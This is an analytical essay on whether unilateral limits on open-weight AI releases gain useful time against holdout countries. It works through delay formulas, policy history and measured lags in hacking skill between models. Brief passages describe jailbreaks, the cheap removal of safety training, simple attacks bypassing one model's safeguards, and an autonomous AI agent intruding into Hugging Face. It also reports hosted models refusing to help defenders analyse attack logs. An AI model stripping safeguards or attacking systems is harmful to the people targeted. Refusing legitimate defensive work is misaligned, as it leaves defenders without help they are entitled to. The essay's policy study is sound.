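# Whether one country's limits on releasing AI model weights buy useful time when other countries do not join

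## The argument for delaying open release when other countries do not

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A government that considers a model too dangerous to release this way can forbid its developers to publish it, require them to get a licence, or make them wait. Such a release restriction binds only developers under that country's law. Developers in a holdout, a country that has not adopted the rule, may publish a comparable model some months later. Anyone can then download it, including people in the country that restricted release. Any useful time the restriction gains is some part of those months.

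The debate is mostly about the United States and China. American companies have the strongest closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. So the country considering a restriction is usually the United States and the holdout is usually China, though a European government acting alone would face two large holdouts.

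### What happens when a developer publishes weights

A language model turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets the weights by training, which means running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Training the most advanced models takes some of the largest computing clusters in the world, but the resulting weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost.

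A developer that keeps its model closed holds the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through a web page or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, shut an account, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Users do get round these controls, for instance with "jailbreaks", prompts worded to draw out answers that the developer meant the model to refuse, but the developer can respond when they do. Some arrangements fall between closed and open, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing a model in stages.

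Open-weight differs slightly from open-source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that open source has traditionally meant publishing the code and data as well, while many "open" AI releases leave those out. The difference hardly matters for misuse, since anyone with the weights can already run and change the model.

The main official American study of open release is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. It describes what changes once weights are released. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data, with far less skill and computing power than building one from scratch. A firm might do this to adapt a model to its own language or trade, but an attacker can also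 do it to remove the safeguards and then share the altered model. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which means that a hospital or bank need not send its data to anyone, but also that nobody outside sees what users do with the model.

The developer also cannot take a model back after releasing its weights. A hosting site can remove the weights, but anyone who has already downloaded them can share them by other means. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another and no single party has control. Licences that prohibit certain uses are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although the licence explicitly prohibited this.

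Release cannot be undone, which is the main reason to consider delay. A government that mistakenly holds back a harmless model can release it a month later, with the loss of a month's use, but it has no equivalent remedy if it mistakenly allows the release of a dangerous one. Takedown requests are a partial remedy because, as NTIA noted, large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be contacted. Such requests might hamper a business built on a withdrawn model, but they would do little to stop a capable attacker with rented or stolen hardware.

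### The futility objection

One argument against acting alone is that the restriction harms domestic firms and protects nobody. Suppose the United States stops its developers from publishing a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a Chinese laboratory publishes an equally capable model some months later. Attackers anywhere then have the capability, just as they would have without the restriction. In the meantime, the American developer has lost users and influence, and American firms that wanted to run a model on their own machines have gone without or built on an older one. When the Chinese model arrives, they switch to it.

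Several writers go further and say that a restriction would make the world less safe. A commentary in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow Chinese progress and would shift global use of open AI towards Chinese models, since most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build frontier models and will build on whatever is open. Hedlin argues that because the United States leads in safety research and hosts an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, its developers are the most likely to work out how to remove dangerous capabilities from open models or build guardrails that users cannot easily remove. If they stop developing open models, those methods will spread more slowly. He adds that if a government proposes joint safety rules for open models but has no open models capable enough to be covered by them, it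 will look as if it only wants to hold back a competitor.

These arguments are serious, but most of them are against measures broader than a delay. Hedlin opposes prohibiting open-weight models and leaving the market to China. A rule that holds back only the weights above some level of danger, and only for some months, leaves American developers free to publish everything below that level. It would do less harm to their competitiveness than a ban, but still some, because the delayed models are the ones that would have competed best. An August 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press takes this middle position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

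Another Just Security article argues that export controls on open-source models are likely to be "porous and ineffective". That is persuasive for rules that try to keep particular foreigners from getting a file that is already public. A release restriction applies before the file is public, so it leaks less. The article proposes deciding how each model is released based on its risk, which is closer to a release restriction than to leaving developers alone.

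Supporters of delay can better answer the futility objection by accepting that one country's restriction cannot permanently stop a capability from spreading. The months of delay can still be useful. If the owners of power grids and hospitals repair their systems between July and October, an attacker who gets the model in October will find fewer ways in than he would have found in July. But if defenders would do nothing with the extra months, the objection stands.

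### Toner's adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the terms commonly used for this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that AI will soon help terrorists or criminals carry out catastrophic attacks and that society cannot reliably stop them, but she disagrees with people who conclude that the only remedy is to prevent access to such models indefinitely.

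Toner's reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls very fast once someone has reached it. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. If a policy targets the moving frontier, regulators have only a few huge, visible projects to watch, but a policy against misuse has to target a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the power grid, which keeps getting cheaper and more widespread. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Control would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

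She instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the newest models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and that these examples are only a sketch.

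She sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. The other is to use "limited, targeted nonproliferation efforts" to delay wide availability, and she openly favours some delay. She adds that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when pressed, to want something like a one- or two-year delay to open releases, which is not far from her own view.

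Toner's argument supports a short restriction, but less directly than people sometimes suggest. She offers the buffer as an alternative to lasting nonproliferation, and her argument is almost entirely about how to use the time. Most of the buffer exists without any rule, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed for their own reasons and open developers take time to catch up. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that catching up took four to seven months for cyber capabilities. A government could follow all of Toner's recommendations for defenders without restricting any release.

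The time gained from a restriction is how long it delays the first open release, which can be shorter than the lag between closed and open models. Suppose a closed model reaches some capability in January and a Chinese developer will publish an equivalent in October, a lag of nine months. If an American developer would have published one in July, a restriction delays the first open release by three months, from July to October. If no American developer would have published one before October, the restriction gains no time, however long the lag.

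Toner acknowledges that her approach may fail because the buffer is too short or the defensive work too hard. Someone may also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. If several new threats arrive within a few years, she does not "particularly like our chances". Her argument covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control.

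### What American policy is now

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, took 332 public comments and reported in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor open models by collecting evidence, measuring their lag behind closed ones, and setting thresholds, while keeping restriction available as a later step. NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this plan, since evidence of a dangerous capability might appear only after someone had built or released a model that had it. If the weights were already public, a restriction could not recall them. NTIA also warned that either openness or restriction could have "unpredictable consequences for the global digital ecosystem".

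In January 2025 the Commerce Department created an export control on model weights as part of what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, applied it to certain advanced closed-weight models, so it did not cover weights that a developer chose to publish. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in which it states that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091, was also removed.

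After an executive order of 2 June 2026, the Trump White House drew up a voluntary framework under which developers submit advanced models for security testing before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported from three people familiar with the framework that open-weight models are exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that an open-weight model that made a leap in capability could come under review later. All of this rests on anonymous accounts. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders still could not establish which models it covered.

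The public record shows no federal rule, as of early December 2026, that forbids, licenses or delays an American developer's release of model weights. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the export directive that temporarily stopped Anthropic's newest models in June concerned models the company hosts itself. Foreign open models are also available. In October, Zhou (2026) found only procurement bills and proposals, and no general ban, in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Federal policy leans towards encouraging open-weight models, which the Department of Energy promotes through its Genesis Open Models Initiative.

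On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A licensing rule would also face a constitutional challenge, though its strength is uncertain because it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises building speech protections into any such rule either way.

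### What the judgement needs

Because no American restriction on open release has yet operated, whoever weighs one has to estimate its effects in advance. That takes four quantities.

- The delay gained: the months by which the rule postpones the first open release of the capability anywhere in the world. The lag sets a ceiling on it, and the true figure may be much lower.
- The defensive work that people can finish in those months and would not have finished otherwise. Work already under way counts only so far as the extra time lets more of it get done before attackers have the model.
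- The cost to domestic developers and to the people who would have used their models, including any lasting shift of users to foreign ones.
- The duration of the rule. Once a holdout has published an equivalent, the rule buys no more time for that capability, but the cost goes on until the government lifts it. A restriction that was worth having for its first few months can therefore become a net loss if nobody has decided when it ends.

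## Working out what a restriction delays, and for whom

To estimate the delay gained, a government has to specify which capability it fears, exactly what the rule would stop, and what developers would have done without the rule.

The capability being restricted has to be defined narrowly enough to test. "Good at hacking" is too broad, because finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it and running a whole intrusion unaided are different skills. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical study of open release, counts something as a substitute only if it is adequate for the particular capability. Figures from Z.ai, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), put the company's Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 ahead of two leading American closed models at finding flaws and behind both at exploiting them. Its release could therefore end the value of a restriction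 aimed at finding flaws, while one aimed at exploiting them kept some value.

The type of rule also matters, since a ban and a ninety-day wait gain different amounts of time. The hardest part is judging whether, without the rule, any developer it covers would have had such a model and published the weights, and when.

### The calculation

Let T_d be the date on which a domestic developer would have published the capability without the rule, and T_f the date of the first equivalent open release from abroad. Without the rule, the public gets the capability on whichever date comes first. With the rule, it gets the capability on T_f. The difference is

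delay gained = max(0, T_f − T_d)

If the foreign model comes out first, the subtraction gives a negative number and the "max" sets the delay gained to zero.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The closed model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. On 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. This example assumes that the two models are equivalent. That is open to dispute, although Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". The example also assumes that an American developer would have published the weights of an equivalent model on one of three dates if no rule had stopped it.

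| Domestic open release without the rule | First foreign open release | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 143 days |
| 7 July 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 52 days |
| 7 September 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 0 days |

In the last row, the Chinese weights are public ten days before the American developer is ready, so the rule holds back a domestic model without protecting anyone.

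These figures assume the rule lasts at least until the foreign release. If the rule made developers wait only 90 days, a model ready on 7 April would come out on 6 July, and the delay gained would be 90 days instead of 143. A model ready on 7 July would still be withheld when GLM-5.3 came out, so the gain would stay at 52 days.

T_f also depends on decisions made abroad. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. If Z.ai had published the weights immediately, the gains in the first two rows would have been 129 and 38 days. The American rule might also change T_f, because a Chinese developer might hurry to fill the gap or might take longer without American weights to study. The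 simple formula leaves this out, so anyone who expects such a reaction would need to estimate T_f separately with and without the rule.

Nobody will know T_d exactly, so it makes sense to weight each possibility by its probability. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance of a domestic release on 7 April, a 20% chance of one on 7 July, and a 70% chance of none before 28 August. The expected delay is 0.1 × 143 + 0.2 × 52, or about 25 days. The percentages are invented, but they show that the expected delay can be far below the 143 days between the closed model and the foreign open one.

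### Warning time that the restriction did not create

All three rows have the same lag because 143 days passed between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, whatever the American developer would have done. Toner calls this warning time the adaptation buffer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) qualifies this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describing the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

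This warning time did not depend on a restriction, because the leading firms have commercial reasons to keep their weights closed. Commey lists subscription revenue, users' dependence on the service, usage data and control of the products built on the model, all of which a firm keeps whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer. In April Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available even as a hosted service, so a rule against publishing its weights would have changed nothing.

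A restriction would have gained time between April and August only if a second American developer had reached the same capability and wanted to publish it. An official who credits the rule with all 143 days is counting time that Anthropic's own decision had already provided.

### What American developers have published

The best available evidence on T_d is what American developers have released. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open language models, lists Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI, IBM, Snowflake and AI21 Labs as American publishers of open weights. Despite this number of publishers, the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in December 2024 on Arena, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. The Chinese lead grew through January 2026.

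Meta's Llama models had been the main American open-weight models. Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025 and then turned towards a more proprietary approach, according to *Thinking Machines Launches Inkling to Challenge Chinese Open Source Dominance*. OpenAI, by contrast, moved towards open release in August 2025 with gpt-oss, two open-weight models, the smaller of which runs in 16 GB of memory. Google and Nvidia kept publishing their Gemma and Nemotron families.

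On 15 July 2026, the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weights model. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave it 41 on a general index of ability, the highest score of any American open model. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 38, Gemma 4 31B scored 29 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 24. Thinking Machines wrote that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 54.3%, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, scored 62.1% and the closed Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%.

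Amazon came closer on 1 December 2026 with Ergo. On a software-engineering test it had kept out of its training data, Amazon (2026) reported 65.4% for Ergo and 58.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the Chinese open models it tested. The closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo scored 74.2%, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 71.3% but behind Kimi at 77.9%. Ergo trailed OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra by much more on Terminal-Bench Science, scoring 21.3% against Astra's 67.9%.

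On this record, an American restriction between April and August 2026 would probably not have delayed the arrival of open models with hacking skill at the level of Mythos Preview. The leading American open model of that summer was weaker at coding than a Chinese one that anyone could already download, and neither was close to the best closed models. The third row of the table is the realistic one. However, general coding scores are only a rough guide to hacking skill, and an American developer could have trained a smaller model specifically for security work.

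Ergo is a better candidate for delay because it beat every other open model in Amazon's comparison on some tests. If a dangerous capability closely tracked scores on those tests, withholding Ergo would have delayed access to that capability until a Chinese developer matched Ergo. That delay might have been short. On FrontierSWE v2, the only public coding test in the comparison where Ergo came first among open models, it scored 31.5% and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 30.2%.

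Developers also change their minds about releasing weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and that her start-up's later models may not be open. OpenAI was publishing weights again in 2025. A restriction can therefore have some value as insurance against a release that nobody currently plans. Its value depends on how likely the release is and how far ahead of foreign open models the released model would be. A government could learn a good deal about both by asking the few developers capable of such a release.

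### Whom the restriction delays

T_f is the date when anyone can download an equivalent, but some people will get the capability sooner by another route. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and scattered defenders, and asks how quickly each group could find a substitute.

**Well-resourced attackers** include state agencies and organised criminal groups. They can steal the weights, train their own model on a hosted model's outputs (distillation), buy access through intermediaries, develop an equivalent themselves or use a foreign release. The restriction stops delaying them as soon as one of these routes works. If T_s is the date on which that happens, the delay for this group is

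max(0, min(T_f, T_s) − T_d)

In the first row of the table, the rule delays the general public by 143 days. If a foreign intelligence agency steals an equivalent model on 7 June, the rule delays that agency by only 61 days. It does not delay an agency that already had its own equivalent in April.

**Opportunistic attackers** have little money or skill and mostly use what is easy to get. They can try to jailbreak a hosted model, make do with an older open one, or wait for the foreign release. Jailbreaking may achieve little. In Anthropic's comparison of its own product with a competitor's, Fasano and colleagues' simple attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models but bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report, cites a demonstration in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's open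 Llama 2 models for less than $200.

A restriction delays opportunistic attackers by nearly the full period. Hardware may delay them a little longer, since the largest open models are hard to run at home. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI accelerators for its Kimi K3 model. But attackers can rent open models from hosting companies. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices.

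**Defenders without privileged access** are the hospitals, small software companies and volunteer maintainers who are not on a developer's list of trusted partners. Mythos Preview went to roughly 50 organisations in April, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more. Everyone else had to use hosted models with stricter safeguards, older open models or models from abroad.

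Hosted models can refuse to help defenders respond to an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Commey recounts that the company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, which triggered their safeguards. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. But it does show that defenders sometimes need weights they can run themselves, and that an American company may turn to a Chinese model to get them. If a country restricts its own models' weights and no foreign model is good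 enough yet, the restriction delays these defenders for as long as it delays opportunistic attackers.

Commey expresses the differences between groups with a formula. If a group finds substitutes at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Open release adds the capability only if the group has no substitute, so the expected addition at that date is e^(−λt) times the capability's usefulness to the group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year, release would add about 39% of the full benefit for those attackers and 50% for defenders. Release would add nearly all of the benefit for opportunistic attackers, whose rate is close to zero.

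Nobody has measured these rates, and the order reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than sophisticated attackers do. The assumption of a steady, independent rate also fits a holdout badly, because when Z.ai publishes a model, everyone gets a substitute on the same day. The earlier formula, which uses dates, handles that better, while Commey's version is more useful for theft and other routes that one group may find long before another.

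A restriction is therefore most effective against large numbers of unskilled attackers and least effective against a foreign state. A government that mainly fears the Chinese or Russian intelligence services will gain little by keeping American weights off the internet. One that fears widespread amateur extortion of hospitals may gain most of T_f − T_d, but the restriction also keeps the model from those hospitals unless they get access another way. In October, for example, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks, in three tiers of access.

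### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argued in 2024 that an open model has to be judged by its marginal risk, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, defines as how far a given model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. A model that can explain how to make a poison adds little risk if a search engine or last year's open model explains it as well. On this view, critics of open release have to show that a model lets somebody do harm they could not otherwise have done, or makes the harm cheaper or easier.

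NTIA used this test in 2024. It found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than sources already on the internet. For cyberattacks, it called the marginal risk unclear and likely to depend on the kind of attack and the attacker's existing abilities. Models have changed a great deal since, so those findings apply only to the models of that time, but the test is still in use.

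Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model adversarially, as an attacker might, and compared its knowledge of biology with that of other models. On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, by Zhang's account, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Two Chinese open models that were already public, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, and the company went ahead with the release.

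Restricting gpt-oss would not have delayed access to the level of skill that all three open models shared, because T_f had already passed. It could have delayed access only to whatever gpt-oss did better. This test may not have been able to measure that difference, since the best models all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release. A government using the same method would want someone other than the developer to run the comparison, on several tests, with the safeguards removed from every model.

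Thinking Machines used similar reasoning a year later in *Inkling-NVFP4*, the model card for Inkling. The card describes tests on versions of the model with their refusals suppressed and concludes that the model posed no risk of "material uplift beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem".

The weakness of this reasoning is that each release becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer makes its comparison. If ten models in a row each add a little danger, all of them can pass, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. American and Chinese developers can each point to the other's latest model. Zhang notes the more practical difficulty that people often struggle to agree on a baseline for such comparisons.

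A comparison on release day also leaves out models that are about to appear. Suppose an American model is clearly more dangerous than any existing open model, but a Chinese equivalent is due in three weeks. The American model's marginal risk on release day is large, but restricting it would gain only three weeks. If the nearest foreign equivalent were a year away, the same comparison would support a much longer delay. Before restricting a model, a government therefore needs to show that it adds something dangerous to what is already public and estimate how long it will be before a foreign developer adds the same thing.

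## Measuring how far foreign open models lag

The lag between closed models and foreign open ones sets an upper limit on the time a restriction can gain. Estimates from the past two years range from three months to about a year, largely because they use different tests and different rules for matching one model with another.

Researchers measure the lag by choosing a level of ability, such as a score of 60% on a certain test, and counting the time between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first open model to do so. OpenAI released the closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which passed several of the same score thresholds, on 20 January 2025. At those levels the lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

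The measured lag depends on the success rate the researcher requires. It may be much shorter if one success in ten attempts is enough than if the model has to succeed most of the time. The lag will also look too long if nobody tested the first open model that would have passed, and too short if nobody tested the first such closed model.

### How an index combines many tests

A single test is useful for only a year or two. Once the best models all score near 100%, it no longer separates them, and the harder test that replaces it often has no results for older models. Researchers get round this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to compare people who had sat different exams. In a common version, the chance that a model solves a task is

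1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

where A is the model's ability, D is the task's difficulty and s is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer searches for the values of A, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores. A model that has taken only some of the tests still gets a place on the scale, because other models' results have fixed how hard those tests are.

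The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, uses an approach inspired by this theory, according to its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On CAISI's scale, a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, it would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% (even odds) to 91% (ten to one).

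The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Small errors in a model's score can change its measured lag by months, as index data published by Epoch AI in May 2026 show. The Chinese open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. If it had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would also have been ahead of it, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so an error of two points would not be surprising.

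### The lag in general ability

In 2024, before it had the index, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Using the index, it put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported a slightly longer average lag of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

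The estimated lag fell from a year to three months because the models and the measurement method both changed, so the fall is not a sound basis for projecting a trend. The rise from three months to four is small compared with the errors in the scores, but it does not support the idea that open models are steadily closing the gap.

A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks found longer lags. It set a threshold at every five percentage points on most of the tests and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so, which gave about 110 data points. Recent open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers do not publish. On both sets, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

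The most likely reason for the difference is that public benchmark questions are on the internet and can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also deliberately train a model on those questions, or on very similar ones, until its score rises. Closed developers can do this too, but they may depend less on benchmark scores because they have more paying customers from whose work they can learn where a model fails. If so, the lag on unfamiliar real work could be even longer.

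Some of the difference may be an artefact of how the tests were run. People who run private benchmarks often run Chinese models through an independent hosting company to keep their questions from the developer, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Some of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of one mathematics benchmark, and another test's questions had passed through closed developers' systems. If this exposure raised closed models' scores, they crossed the thresholds early and the lag looks too long. The private figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar tasks, but the true lag could well be shorter than eight months.

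CAISI's comparison of American and Chinese models falls between the two. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable open model at its release. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which is a lag of six months.

These figures all apply to people who can run or rent the largest open models. People who want to use a home computer wait longer. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in August 2025 models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

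### The lag in hacking skill

A government worried about a particular capability needs to know how far foreign open models lag in that capability, and the best evidence is on hacking. AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months is based on two kinds of test.

One test is a set of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking weak cryptography. A technically trained person with little security experience could typically solve 18, while the hardest eight require an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Both are closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

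For the other kind, AISI built simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. The one it reports in detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it. Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the frontier in hacking, so DeepSeek lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test.

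AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not stay focused through a long task. The networks have no defenders watching for intruders, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on a well-protected company. Still, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and the newer models lagged by less.

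The comparison also gives each model the same limit on computation, even though the models' prices differ. Each could process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, in a run on the simulated network. At list prices, such a run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and a little more than half that with GLM-5.2. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts with the open model, which makes the lag somewhat shorter for that attacker.

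CAISI ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2's hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure more credible. But Opus 4.6 was no longer the leading closed model. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen, and CAISI placed GLM-5.2 well below the strongest American models.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, closed part of that gap. UK AISI / CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning each one into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. The most capable closed models achieved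 this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten by mid-May. An open model therefore reached the dangerous level in July if that level means being able to complete this attack at all. If it means completing the attack more often than not, Kimi K3 had not reached it, and the lag was still growing.

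Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues report, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This ranking does not measure how far the model lags behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that lag in October, using a version of its index restricted to cyber tests. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open models and matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI and CAISI had found a shorter lag of four months for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, but they used different tests, so the two estimates do not show that the lag grew over the summer.

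### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was announced in April, and GLM-5.3's weights were released 143 days later, in August. That gap measures a lag only if the two models are equivalent. If they are, the most worrying new capability of the spring became available to everyone in less than five months, under the permissive MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

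SecureWorld's *Alert* had reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities, which would make the lag even shorter, at 70 days. The comparison centred on one kind of flaw, in which a website shows a user someone else's records if the user changes an identifying number in the request. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms.

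That is a narrow basis for calling the models equal, and it concerns only finding flaws. Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. GLM-5.2 was much weaker at this, scoring 24% on ExploitBench.

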